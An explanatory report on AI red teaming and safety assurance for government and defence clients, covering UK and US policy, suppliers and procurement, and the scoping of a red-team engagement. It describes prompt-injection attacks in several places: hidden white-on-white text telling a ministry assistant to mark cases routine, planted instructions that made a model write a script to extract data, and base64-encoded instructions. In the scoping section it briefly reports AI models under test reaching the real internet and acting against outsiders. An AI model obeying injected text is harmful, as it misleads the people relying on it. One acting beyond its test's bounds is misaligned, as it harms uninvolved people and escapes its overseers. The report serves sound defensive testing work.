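# AI red teaming and safety assurance for government, defence and other high-risk clients

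## What is AI red teaming for a government or defence client, and who does it?

AI red teaming is testing in which people or programs act as an adversary, or as a careless user, to find the ways an AI system fails. Governments, armed forces, banks and energy companies commission it before they rely on a system, and sometimes again while they are using it. Some use their own staff, while others hire consultancies, specialist testers, non-profits or defence contractors. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. Red teams therefore often have help that a real attacker would lack.

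Red teaming supplies evidence for AI assurance, the wider work of gathering and communicating evidence that an AI system does what it should, does nothing it should not, and meets the law and policy that apply to it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides this work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating its risks against agreed benchmarks, and communicating the findings to those who must decide whether to trust it. A red team mostly does the measuring. The guidance states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", and someone other than the red team has to set the standard for whether a failure is tolerable.

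People in defence use "assurance" more loosely than the definitions suggest. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) drew on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers and found that people used the term for anything from narrow technical testing to the whole compliance process.

### One assistant, five kinds of test

Suppose a ministry gives its staff an assistant built on a large language model, the kind of AI that underlies ChatGPT. The assistant reads incoming letters and reports, searches the ministry's files, summarises what it finds and passes urgent cases to an official. The ministry is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. Several kinds of tester could examine the assistant, each looking at something different.

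| Activity | What the tester examines | What the ministry receives |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | The model's answers to a fixed set of questions, the same for every model | A score for comparing models |
| Penetration testing | Whether an intruder can get into the servers, accounts and databases behind the assistant | Proven routes in, with their consequences and repairs |
| Compliance audit | Whether the ministry's records and practices conform to law and internal policy | A list of gaps against the requirements |
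| Verification and validation | Whether the assistant meets its written specification (verification) and does the job officials need on their own documents (validation) | Grounds for accepting or rejecting it |
| Red teaming | Whether an adversary or a careless user can make the assistant mislead staff, leak a file or misuse a tool | Ways it fails, and the conditions under which it does |

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) treats red teaming as one discipline within testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). In practice, the activities overlap more than the table shows.

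Buyers confused red teaming with penetration testing even before AI. *Red Team Definition*, from The Cyber Scheme, a UK body for the cyber-testing trade, attributes this to a lack of standard definitions and a belief that red teaming is simply the better product, which lead clients to ask for something other than what they need. With AI systems, the difference also has a technical cause. Suppose someone sends the ministry a letter containing a line, in white text on a white page, that tells any AI reader to mark the case as routine. When the assistant retrieves the letter, the hidden line enters the same stream of text as the ministry's own instructions, and the model may follow it. An urgent case would then never reach an official. Nobody has stolen a password or touched a server, so a penetration tester who looked only for unauthorised access would correctly report that the infrastructure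 was sound.

This attack is a prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its operator's wishes. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) argue that penetration testers should widen what they count as success, using a similar case in which planted text leads a security team's assistant to downgrade a serious alert. They would count such a failure as a penetration if the attacker had a feasible route, the testers had a threat model (a written statement of who might attack, with what access and skill, and to what end), the behaviour was observable, and it defeated one of the system's purposes. A poor summary that no attacker induced would be an ordinary error under their definition. Because a model can respond differently to the same input, they also want reports to give a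 success rate, or the conditions for repeating the result, where a conventional report might describe a single chain of steps.

Their example is invented, but Microsoft's internal red team has used the same technique on real products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team altered models' behaviour and extracted private data by hiding instructions in documents. This is a company's account of tests on its own products, though the findings are unflattering to it.

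Red teaming is harder to distinguish from benchmarking. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a benchmark measures harms that somebody has already thought of, whereas a red team can look for new ones. In one operation, they persuaded a model to accept a scammer's objective and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, which gave them an automated phone scammer to study. But red teams also automate their attacks, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that the more automated methods blur the difference. A supplier that runs a stored list of hostile prompts and reports the percentage that worked has done something close to benchmarking, even if it sells the work as red teaming.

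Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a piece of software satisfies a requirement, which the UK government guidance lists as formal verification. The ministry could use this method to verify that the assistant never opens files above a certain classification, if ordinary access controls enforce the rule. It could not easily verify that the assistant "summarises letters faithfully", because a learned model's behaviour depends on wording and context in ways that, as Allahbakhsh and colleagues note, nobody can specify exhaustively.

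### What the Ministry of Defence means by red teaming

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, later used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations. By the 1980s the US National Security Agency had red teams that played the attacker against classified computer systems. The term reached a wide AI audience only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what was then the biggest AI red-teaming exercise.

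Military planners, meanwhile, kept an older and broader sense of the term. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines red teaming as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking to help someone make a better decision or a more robust product. This kind of red teaming is meant to counter human errors such as deferring to authority, agreeing for the sake of agreement, and ending the search for information too soon. The handbook's first example is the Chilcot Inquiry's criticism of how Britain went to war in Iraq, including how officials presented intelligence with unjustified certainty. The third edition moves away from dedicated red teams towards a "red team mindset" that any official can practise daily. The handbook remains in circulation, and an April 2026 notice, Wired-Gov's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026), recommends it to all government departments.

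An exercise of this kind on the ministry's assistant would test the business case rather than the software. The team would ask whether officials have assumed that summaries save time, what they would do if the supplier withdrew the model, and whether anyone considered a better search tool instead. The handbook's closest equivalent to an AI red team is a "red cell", a group that takes on the viewpoint of an adversary. The ministry warns that people often confuse red cells with red teams. A defence contract that specifies only "red teaming" therefore leaves unclear whether the client wants its plans questioned, its network attacked or its AI system manipulated.

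Majumdar and colleagues think the AI field has come to define red teaming too narrowly. They say a red team should start work before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and that most current practice instead looks for flaws in finished models. They have a point about timing, since a tester who arrives a month before launch can find defects but will rarely stop a bad project. However, suppliers now sell red teaming in the narrower sense.

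### Testing a system and testing a model

Under that narrower meaning, firms sell two services. A deployer pays for a test of its whole system, which includes the model, its instructions, data, tools, filters and human operators. The deployer wants to know whether someone can make that system fail at its specific job. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic pays for a test of its model and the protections around it. Testers examine what dangerous help the model could give and carry out safeguard testing, which checks whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop misuse.

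A developer's good safeguard results don't cover a ministry's own assistant, because the attackers are different. In most safeguard testing, the attacker is the user, who types a request for help with a weapon or a fraud. The ministry's users are its own officials, and the main concern is an outsider who never logs in but hides instructions in a letter. A model that reliably refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still obey a hidden line asking it to mark the letter as routine, because that request doesn't look harmful.

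The software around the model matters as much as the model itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attacks on a bare model may not work against a finished product, and that testers who ignore the ordinary software around a model miss weaknesses an attacker would use. In one operation, the team found a route to private user data that testing the model alone would have missed. They used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions, planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract the data. In another product, which processed video with AI, the flaw was in an outdated media component rather than the model, and it let an attacker reach internal resources through a malicious file.

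Results also fail to carry over in the other direction. The ministry's assistant might pass its test because a filter strips hidden text from letters and because the assistant cannot send email. Another department that runs the same model without the filter could not rely on that result. The same mistake can also have very different consequences when a model drafts fiction and when it summarises patient records. Results differ between models too. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a large model may understand and obey a malicious instruction written in an encoding such as base64, while a smaller one does not follow it because it cannot read it.

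If a developer's testers find that a trick works on a model, the ministry's testers should suspect that it also works on their assistant and try it first. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for treating AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming, because attackers target the weakest part of a system and AI products increasingly consist of many layers of software around a model. This argument is persuasive for the ministry's assistant, but less so for other work that Microsoft's team does, such as checking how a chatbot answers someone in despair. That work involves no intruder and requires psychologists more than network specialists.

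The distinction also affects what defence clients can buy. Officials told Karner and colleagues that assurance suppliers concentrate on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), while their own organisations need tests for a much wider range of systems. Defence and police forces also use AI in uncrewed vehicles and facial recognition, where a supplier's experience of testing chatbots is of limited use.

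### Who sells the work

Public catalogues and job advertisements show what firms offer, but they do not prove that a client bought it or that it worked. On this evidence, the suppliers fall into a few types.

Applied AI consultancies test AI systems as well as build them. Faculty, a London firm founded in 2014, offers risk assessment, safety guidelines, training and red-teaming exercises through its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety* listing on G-Cloud 14, a UK government purchasing catalogue. It charges £700 to £3,000 per unit per day and has staff cleared up to Developed Vetting, a high level of UK security clearance. The firm answers "No" under "security services", so a ministry that also wanted a penetration test would have to look beyond this listing. Faculty also advertised, in an undated post for a senior manager, "model red teaming and safeguard testing" with laboratories such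 as OpenAI and Anthropic, in a unit that also serves national security clients. The firm therefore builds and tests AI for government while testing models for the companies that make them, which bears on its independence.

Specialist testers sell evaluation as their main product. Advai, another British firm, lists automated stress tests for systems that interpret images, read printed text or process language, at £30,000 per licence per month. That price is for software that a client can run in the cloud or on its own machines, while Faculty charges for people's time, so the two prices are not directly comparable. Advai's coverage of image recognition is closer to the wider range that defence clients want. The firm also claims that there are "no known market equivalents" for its stress testing and red teaming of AI, which is hard to reconcile with Faculty's entry in the same catalogue.

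Non-profits such as Humane Intelligence, based in the United States, organise exercises in which people from outside the developer try to make models fail. The argument for this format is that a varied crowd should find more of the ways a model can do harm than a small team of engineers would. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports broad professional support for such public exercises but few attempts to run them.

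Defence test contractors have a background in running test ranges and testing aircraft and vehicles. QinetiQ, a British company, runs testing and evaluation at 16 Ministry of Defence sites under a long-term agreement, and Karner and colleagues credit the arrangement with Europe's first successful demonstration of a piloted aircraft teamed with an autonomous one. For AI in physical equipment, access to such sites may matter more than skill with prompts. But a buyer should check what a contractor means by "red teaming". The red-teaming service that QinetiQ (2024) lists for government is a cyber exercise in which a simulated intruder moves through the client's network towards its key assets and tries to take data out, and its description doesn't mention attacks on AI models.

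Cyber-evaluation firms work mainly with AI developers. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how well advanced models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. These tests help assess how dangerous a model would be if an attacker used it, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a ministry's AI assistant would resist malicious instructions in a letter.

The size of this trade depends on what is counted. The commonly used figure, £1.01 billion for the UK in 2024, comes from an analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published in DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). It is an estimate of gross value added, which is roughly a firm's sales minus its spending on bought-in goods and services. It covers 524 firms: 84 assurance specialists, 225 AI developers, 182 diversified companies and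 33 businesses that adopted AI and do assurance in-house. The specialists account for £0.36 billion of the total. The figure excludes universities and non-profits such as Humane Intelligence because they do not sell commercial services.

DSIT's £1.01 billion total covers consulting, training and governance work as well as technical tools, so it does not measure spending on red teaming. DSIT gives no separate figure for adversarial tests, which may well be a small part of the total. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders for the same study, 98% were familiar with risk assessments and 35% with red teaming. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats the £1.01 billion figure but adds that independent firms make up a relatively small portion of the market, and that the quality of what the market sells is "currently unclear".

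## When must a government or defence body test an AI system, and when does it hire outsiders?

Ministry of Defence policy requires British defence staff to test an AI system before they rely on it, and to bring in outside help if they lack the competence to handle it themselves. The policy does not mention red teaming, although some of its duties are hard to meet without it. In the United States, civilian agencies must test AI that affects people's rights or safety before they deploy it. The US military follows separate rules, which give its leaders more discretion to waive tests.

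### What British defence policy covers

The main British text is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). It is an internal directive rather than a law. It binds the department's own staff and affects suppliers mainly through what those staff ask of them. "Must" marks a compulsory step and "should" a recommended one, but even the compulsory steps are somewhat flexible. A cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Teams may also tailor a requirement that their kind of AI cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk.

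The published text is version 1.1, from November 2024. The department undertook to review it at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026. The text is only Part 1, the directive. Part 2 contains the guidance, including the method for assessing a project's risk. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a discussion tool made with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes Part 2 as an ethical risk assessment toolkit that is not available to the general public. Outsiders can therefore read who must approve a given level of risk, but not how staff determine that level.

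JSP 936 covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images, language models used in human resources, and tools that help commanders plan. It leaves out public search engines, predictive text on phones, and common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when their output carries little risk. If the Ministry of Defence ran the letter-reading assistant described earlier, the policy would probably apply, because the assistant influences which cases officials see first.

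For the excluded office tools, checking the output is up to the user. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports from a Freedom of Information request that the department leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. JSP 936 requires staff to label documents they used AI to produce, at least for systems within its scope, but this labelling does not create a list of those documents.

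### Who must approve the risk

A team must carry out an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project, and again when a material change to its scope or outputs alters the risk. The team weighs each risk's impact and likelihood to reach one of five ratings, which determines how senior the approver must be.

| Rating | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the department's most senior civil servants, or ministers by exception |
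| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The Top Level Budget organisation, one of the large units that hold the department's budgets, which may delegate the decision |

The Ministry of Defence bases the level of approval on residual risk, the risk that remains once controls are in place and working. Suppose a team judges that the assistant could send an urgent case to the bottom of the pile and rates this as a major risk. The team then adds a filter to strip hidden text from letters and asks officials to check a sample of routine cases. If it now rates the residual risk as moderate, approval moves from a defence-wide committee to the unit that holds the budget.

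The lower rating is justified only if the filter works. The filter's designer is badly placed to judge that, so someone else has to try to get hidden text past it. But the first assessment happens at the outset, when there may be no filter to attack. JSP 936 asks teams to manage risk throughout a system's life and to re-assess "as necessary", but it does not specifically require a new rating when a test fails. Although a successful attack on the filter is a reason to raise the rating, a hurried team could argue against doing so because the project's scope had not changed.

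Existing policy also has a special rule for AI used in kinetic effects (physical force) and AI used in novel or contentious applications. Teams must refer these to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets the department's AI policy, "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". It is unclear from this wording whether every weapon project goes to the unit or only those with a high enough rating. Either way, using AI in a weapon does not by itself send the decision to a minister. If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, any team must safely halt development or deployment until it can manage the risk.

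### Whether the policy requires red teaming

Several testing duties in JSP 936 suggest a need for red teaming, though the document does not use the term. Teams must show that a system works across its operational design domain (the conditions in which it has been shown to perform acceptably), including at the edges. Under paragraph 171, they must also show that the system behaves safely when given inputs from outside that domain. For the letter-reading assistant, the domain might be typed letters in English. Testers would then give it handwritten letters, damaged files and letters in other languages, and check whether it passes them to an official or guesses.

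The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that nobody can test every input outside a system's domain. Elsewhere it asks teams to define and demonstrate an appropriate response only to those that are "reasonably expected", so someone must decide what is reasonable to expect. An engineer will tend to think of damaged files, while an attacker will think of white text on a white page. If the domain is defined as typed letters in English, a letter containing that white text still falls inside it.

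Paragraph 197 requires security analyses to cover conventional risks and the risk that an adversary interferes with the AI's performance, for example by giving it a misleading input that makes it produce a wrong output. That description fits both prompt injection and a pattern painted on a vehicle to fool an image recogniser. But the requirement is only for an analysis, which a team could write without testing the system, by listing threats and the controls that ought to stop them. Paragraph 81 requires teams to tell the person who owns the risk about all remaining *known* vulnerabilities, but a team that never attacks its own system will know of few.

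Paragraph 209 also requires assurance to cover how the system behaves wherever it might reasonably be expected to leave its operational design domain. In many defence uses, an adversary could push it out of that domain. When the department buys civilian robots and vehicles for military use, teams must identify how military conditions differ from those the product was designed for, and test how far its performance drops. The directive emphasises the greater chance of hostile action.

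Together, these paragraphs make it hard to justify putting an AI system within an enemy's reach without having someone attack it first. They leave the method to the team. There is a case for that, since "red teaming" already means several things in defence, and one prescribed exercise would not suit both a chatbot and a drone. The drawback is that a team can count a desk study as a test. *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is more explicit. Its template for national security bodies includes a system card, a structured record of an AI system's properties, with space for red-teaming results, so a buyer could at least see from an empty box that nobody had done the work.

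Paragraph 206 of JSP 936 also introduces "assurance risk", the risk that comes from the assurance process itself. It arises because engineers cannot always trace a learned system's behaviour back to a written requirement, or predict a specific output. Where this presents too much risk, the Ministry of Defence states that "AI must not be adopted", but it sets no numerical threshold.

The next two paragraphs soften it. Some systems can tolerate individual errors if the overall outcome is acceptable. Where AI replaces a person, as with software that plans routes for vehicles, a team may argue that it is no riskier than the person was. This comparison works well for ordinary mistakes but badly for attacks. Even if a clerk misfiles as many letters as the assistant does, a team that compared only their average error rates would miss that an attacker can make the assistant misfile a chosen letter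 by adding text that the clerk cannot see.

### Buying AI from a supplier

Paragraph 198 holds AI that the department buys to the same standard as AI that it builds. Luke Pollard, then a defence minister, repeated the rule in an answer to Parliament recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). The Ministry of Defence admits that this is harder for AI than for traditional software, and that its teams may have to set up extra assurance capabilities when a supplier's evidence falls short. Providing that extra assurance is one of the main opportunities for outside testers.

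The buying team must also write the supplier's duties into its requirements. The supplier must show that it is competent to deliver a product that deserves the confidence its use requires. If it builds on someone else's software, it must give "compelling arguments" that this has not undermined confidence in the result. Most firms selling an assistant to government build on a large language model that they did not train, so their argument has to rest on tests of the finished product and on whatever the model's developer discloses. Another paragraph requires the provenance of all training and testing data to be assured and documented. Few buyers of a commercial language model could meet that requirement literally, because developers rarely disclose their training data in full.

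The AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the Defence AI Centre published in 2026, turns the directive into paperwork. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, the centre offers suppliers templates for several kinds of record:

- A model card is a short, regularly updated document that sets out a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations.
- A data card is a further record, because a model card alone does not make the risks visible.
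- A system card covers the deployed system and its surroundings, and is meant to be the "single source of truth" about risks at that level.

A developer's safeguard results could support a model card for the letter-reading assistant, but not the system card. The system card would have to describe the filter, the file search, the officials and what happens when someone sends a hostile letter.

Whittaker also describes a map of recommended activities, the evidence each one needs, and the route for escalating problems from the development team to senior officials. The centre wants assurance to be a continuing cycle, with teams reviewing risks after deployment. It also wants business, technical and user groups represented, so that both operators and engineers test a system. The part on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

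Documents like these help only if the buyer reads them critically. Powell and Oswald (2024), who proposed the system card for national security, warn that assurance can easily become a "rubber-stamping exercise" when the buyer does not scrutinise the system closely enough. Contracts can also undermine assurance. JSP 936 requires teams to keep monitoring a system's performance in use, but only recommends that contracts provide access to data, algorithms and models over the system's life. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the US think tank CSIS, argues that contracts do not yet include these monitoring duties. Without such terms, the department may have to monitor a product whose supplier is not obliged to give it information about the latest update.

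### How far the department follows its own policy

Each part of the Ministry of Defence has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure that the right processes exist and who submits an annual statement backed by evidence that auditors can check. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 bodies with such an officer, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office. These officers do not test, certify or assure individual systems, so their statements can show whether a testing process exists but not whether a particular system resisted attack.

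In October 2025 the department described this work as "at a formative stage". Over half of the bodies had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority reported that they were not yet using AI. The Army wanted governance that was not "overly bureaucratic". Because the report summarises self-assessments, its admissions of weakness are more credible than its claim that governance matches the level of AI activity. Critics outside the department are harsher. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards threaten human control.

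Ministers have since pushed for speed. In June 2026 the government set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff and works first on intelligence processing and military planning. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says the taskforce will work responsibly and will have "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". Anyone testing for the taskforce would need to check whether those controls include the approvals in JSP 936. If they do, the systems closest to military operations could reach users with fewer checks than a human resources tool.

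British civilian departments have less strict guidance. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* offers public-sector teams a shared method for testing systems from rule-based software to AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text.

### The American rules

US policy separates civilian from national security uses. The main civilian text is memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it against the outcomes expected in real use, plan how to reduce the risks, and complete an impact assessment that includes an independent review. After deployment,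 the agency must keep monitoring the system. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply.

Under the memorandum, an agency that cannot see a vendor's model or code must still test the system by other means, such as sending queries and studying the answers. Most buyers of commercial language models lack that access, and many red teams also work without it.

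An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt from the full requirements. The largest exemption covers national security systems, broadly those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. This exemption depends on what a system does rather than who owns it, so the Pentagon's recruitment software could fall under the memorandum while its targeting software would not.

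Autonomous weapons have their own directive, DoD Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It calls for realistic testing to show that a weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries who take countermeasures. This comes closer to explicitly requiring adversarial testing than anything in JSP 936.

By contrast, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy prioritises speed. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and held that moving too slowly was more dangerous than imperfectly aligned AI. He also set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. Thirty days would leave testers little time to learn a new model, attack it inside a military system and retest it after repairs.

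Congress has put some duties into law, where the board cannot override them. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security and to form a team that will develop a common framework for assessing AI models. The act leaves most of the content of this testing regime to officials. Congress passes a new authorisation act every year, usually in December, so the details can change quickly. The White House memorandum can also be replaced quickly, as its predecessor lasted barely a year.

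American defence officials appear to want to expand red teaming. Slides by Johnson (2025) on the Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit, which helps project teams document their case that a system is dependable, list "Frontier AI Red Teaming" alongside the development of assurance capability. The slides do not require anyone to commission a test.

### Why intelligence agencies test in-house and the armed forces hire help

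Neither country's rules specify who should do the testing. The best public account of British practice is by Karner and colleagues, who held 15 interviews between August and October 2025. The interviews covered intelligence, defence and policing, so some findings rest on one or two people. The interviewees also mostly described their own organisations, in a field where outsiders can check very little.

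Intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when hardly any firms sold assurance. They already employed people with the skills to test AI, so they built their own processes and have mostly kept them. One agency reviews models, traces their origins and audits them in-house, and uses outside tools only for certain specialist tasks. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, wrote software called Bailo to store models with their model cards. Each card goes through a technical review and a policy review. GCHQ has released the software publicly, so other organisations can copy the process, but they need their own staff to run it. One interviewee thought that national security bodies generally do assurance well, but no published test results confirm this.

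One interviewee said defence has "pockets of excellence" in assessing the safety and performance of equipment, but others described its assurance of AI as "nascent" or "not mature". The armed forces have long experience of dangerous trials, but they are short of AI specialists, secure computing and data infrastructure. They are also much larger than the agencies, which makes it harder to apply one approach everywhere. For these reasons, several interviewees considered outside suppliers "critical". Culture is also an obstacle. One official said colleagues see assurance as standing still while everyone else runs towards delivery.

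An outside tester can bring in further suppliers. When police forces wanted an independent test of the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition, they went to the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, which subcontracted a private company. Some police interviewees also worried about becoming locked in to suppliers. Police cannot describe sensitive work to the whole market, so they return to the few firms that already have clearance. The concern therefore applies to firms that test AI as well as those that sell it.

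In-house testers know the organisation and can see its secrets. Once a team exists, it can work quickly, and the organisation keeps what the team learns about AI. Some officials preferred this arrangement simply because it avoided months of vetting a new company and because they saw existing processes as "free resources". However, Karner and colleagues also found that a team takes a lot of money and staff to establish. In-house teams can also fail to share what they learn, and interviewees complained that government bodies often do not know what their peers have already tested.

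Outside testers are available immediately and bring methods the client may not have thought of. The testing supplier bears the cost and risk of hiring specialists. Several officials also wanted someone independent to check vendors' claims, rather than relying on vendors to assess their own products. But outsiders may know little about how the client will use the system, and may not be able to see the data or operations that would make the test realistic. The client's own staff also learn less. Without a recognised certificate for testers, buyers struggle to tell good work from bad.

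Some organisations have less choice than these lists suggest. One without specialists cannot start testing in-house next month, and one whose data no outsider may see cannot hand over the whole job. Where in-house competence is insufficient, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires teams to bring in external organisations to supervise the ministry's staff and develop their competence. A firm that only delivers a report would meet just part of this requirement, because it should also leave the client better able to do the next test.

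### A contract for outside assurance

The Ministry of Defence's *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025) shows that the department buys this kind of help. The notice covers contracts to support the Defence AI Centre, awarded in December 2025 after 49 tenders. Deloitte, the accountancy and consulting firm, won the lot for AI assurance, and Advai, the specialist tester, won the lot for data science. The five lots are worth £17.5 million together, and the notice gives no separate figure for assurance. It lists price as the only award criterion, and choosing a tester that way would be worrying. But the notice may not describe the competition accurately, because it also has what looks like a placeholder where an earlier notice's reference number should be.

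The notice calls the work "client-side" support, meaning that the firms help the department act as a customer. Deloitte also sells to the department. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) lists Deloitte and Faculty among 26 firms chosen to develop decision-support software for Asgard, an Army targeting programme. The two arrangements may never overlap, but if they did, Deloitte could end up assessing its own software or a competitor's.

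### Government sets the threshold, industry tests, government validates

One government interviewee described an ambition to combine the two approaches. Government would set the criteria and thresholds a system must meet. Contractors and other outside firms would build systems and assure them to those standards. Government would then validate the result, using its own testers or a third party. Karner and colleagues list this among several mixed arrangements that would keep the benefits of competition while supporting the parts of defence that lack technical skill.

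For the letter-reading assistant, the ministry might require that hidden instructions change how a case is handled in no more than one in a thousand attempts by an attacker who can post letters but cannot see the system. The supplier would test against that figure, fix the faults it found and submit its evidence. The ministry's validators would then write hostile letters that the supplier had never seen. These new letters are essential because re-running the supplier's own attacks would confirm its results but reveal little about the attacks it had missed.

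The model depends on thresholds that mostly do not exist. JSP 936 tells teams to set performance targets that match the risk, but gives no figures. Interviewees told Karner and colleagues that such high-level guidance leaves companies unsure what standard a system must meet, and the researchers recommend turning it into detailed benchmarks. Those would help in testing ordinary accuracy, but a fixed benchmark for hostile inputs would become outdated as attackers changed their methods, and suppliers could tune their products to pass it. A threshold for resistance to attack would have to specify the attacker's skill, access and time as well as a success rate.

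The shortage of skills is a bigger problem. Defence hires outsiders partly because it lacks people who can test AI, and it needs many of the same people to set a sensible threshold or validate a supplier's evidence. Using a third party for validation would ease the shortage, but someone in government would still have to judge the third party's work. Some officials would also resist outsourcing validation. One told the researchers that an assurance process in which everything happened "outside of Crown control" would be neither desirable nor trustworthy.

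A cheaper approach would match the amount of checking to the risk. Outside firms could handle most of the assurance for a tool that drafts job advertisements, while government's few specialists concentrated on systems that affect the use of force. Several interviewees wanted tiers like these, but some organisations had not yet worked out which of their uses were high-risk. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* presents the Arena, a pilot platform, as a way for suppliers to demonstrate models on defence tasks. The Arena could help to sort candidates early, but Karner and colleagues point out that AI is hard to test in such competitions once engineers have built it into a larger platform, and a system's most serious weaknesses may appear only then.

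## How is a red-team engagement scoped, authorised and contained?

Before the first attack, the client and the testers agree in writing what the system consists of, who might attack it, what would count as a failure, how much of the system the testers may see and what they must not touch. These decisions largely determine what the results mean. They also protect outsiders. In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models undergoing security tests had reached the real internet and acted against companies and people who had no part in the tests.

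### Describing the system under test

The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, divides the system under test into the model, the implementation around it (such as filters and stored instructions), the wider infrastructure, and behaviour at runtime, when people and other software act on the output. A client who asks for a red team of "the chatbot" may be thinking only of the model.

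The following example is invented. An army maintenance depot has an assistant that drafts orders for spare parts. Suppliers email quotations, delivery notes and notices that a newer part has replaced an older one, and software converts each document to text. A contractor runs a commercial language model for the depot on a government cloud service. The model reads the text, looks up stock levels in a database and drafts an order with a part number, quantity, supplier, price and one-sentence reason. A human approver sees the draft beside a link to the source document, and approves, amends or rejects it. The assistant cannot place an order itself.

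A usable description also records the model's version, the exact wording of its instructions and the settings of each filter. If the contractor updates the model halfway through the test, the early and late results apply to two different systems. The description should also cover routine components, such as the software that converts documents to text, because that software may pass the model words that the approver cannot see on the page.

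### Writing the threat model

The depot's threat model has three entries.

| Who | Access and skill | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| A dishonest supplier | Sends documents through the normal channel and knows the part numbers, but cannot see the assistant's instructions | To sell the depot parts it does not need |
| A hostile intelligence service | Controls a small supplier's email account, with skilled staff and months to prepare | To leave vehicles without a critical part |
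| A hurried depot clerk | Has a legitimate login and means no harm | To clear a backlog by uploading documents that nobody has checked |

The supplier and the intelligence service would both plant text in a document, but to produce different orders. A supplier who hopes to keep the contract needs an order that looks normal, perhaps for twelve pumps instead of four. An intelligence service might need only one wrong order, timed to arrive before a deployment. Testers who tried only large, crude changes to quantities would learn little about either. The clerk matters because an upload may bypass checks that the depot applies to incoming email.

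Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024), has testers write a risk scenario before an attack scenario. The risk scenario describes what could go wrong for the system's owner, and the attack scenario describes how someone would bring it about. This order helps keep a team from spending its time on attacks it already knows how to perform. For the depot, the risk scenario is that vehicles stand idle because the wrong part arrived, so an attack that makes the assistant swear at a clerk isn't relevant.

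Military testers have an older way of doing the same job. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, first issued its guide to "cyber table tops" in 2018. In these exercises, one group explains how it would carry out a mission and another works out how to disrupt it by attacking the systems involved. The exercise is cheap because it uses no computers, and it brings together the people who understand the mission and those who understand the attacks.

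The depot also records that the test excludes a corrupt approver, theft of the stock database and an attack on the company that trained the model. These are real dangers, but other people are responsible for them. Without this record, a senior officer who later reads that the assistant passed may assume the test covered these threats.

### Agreeing what counts as a failure

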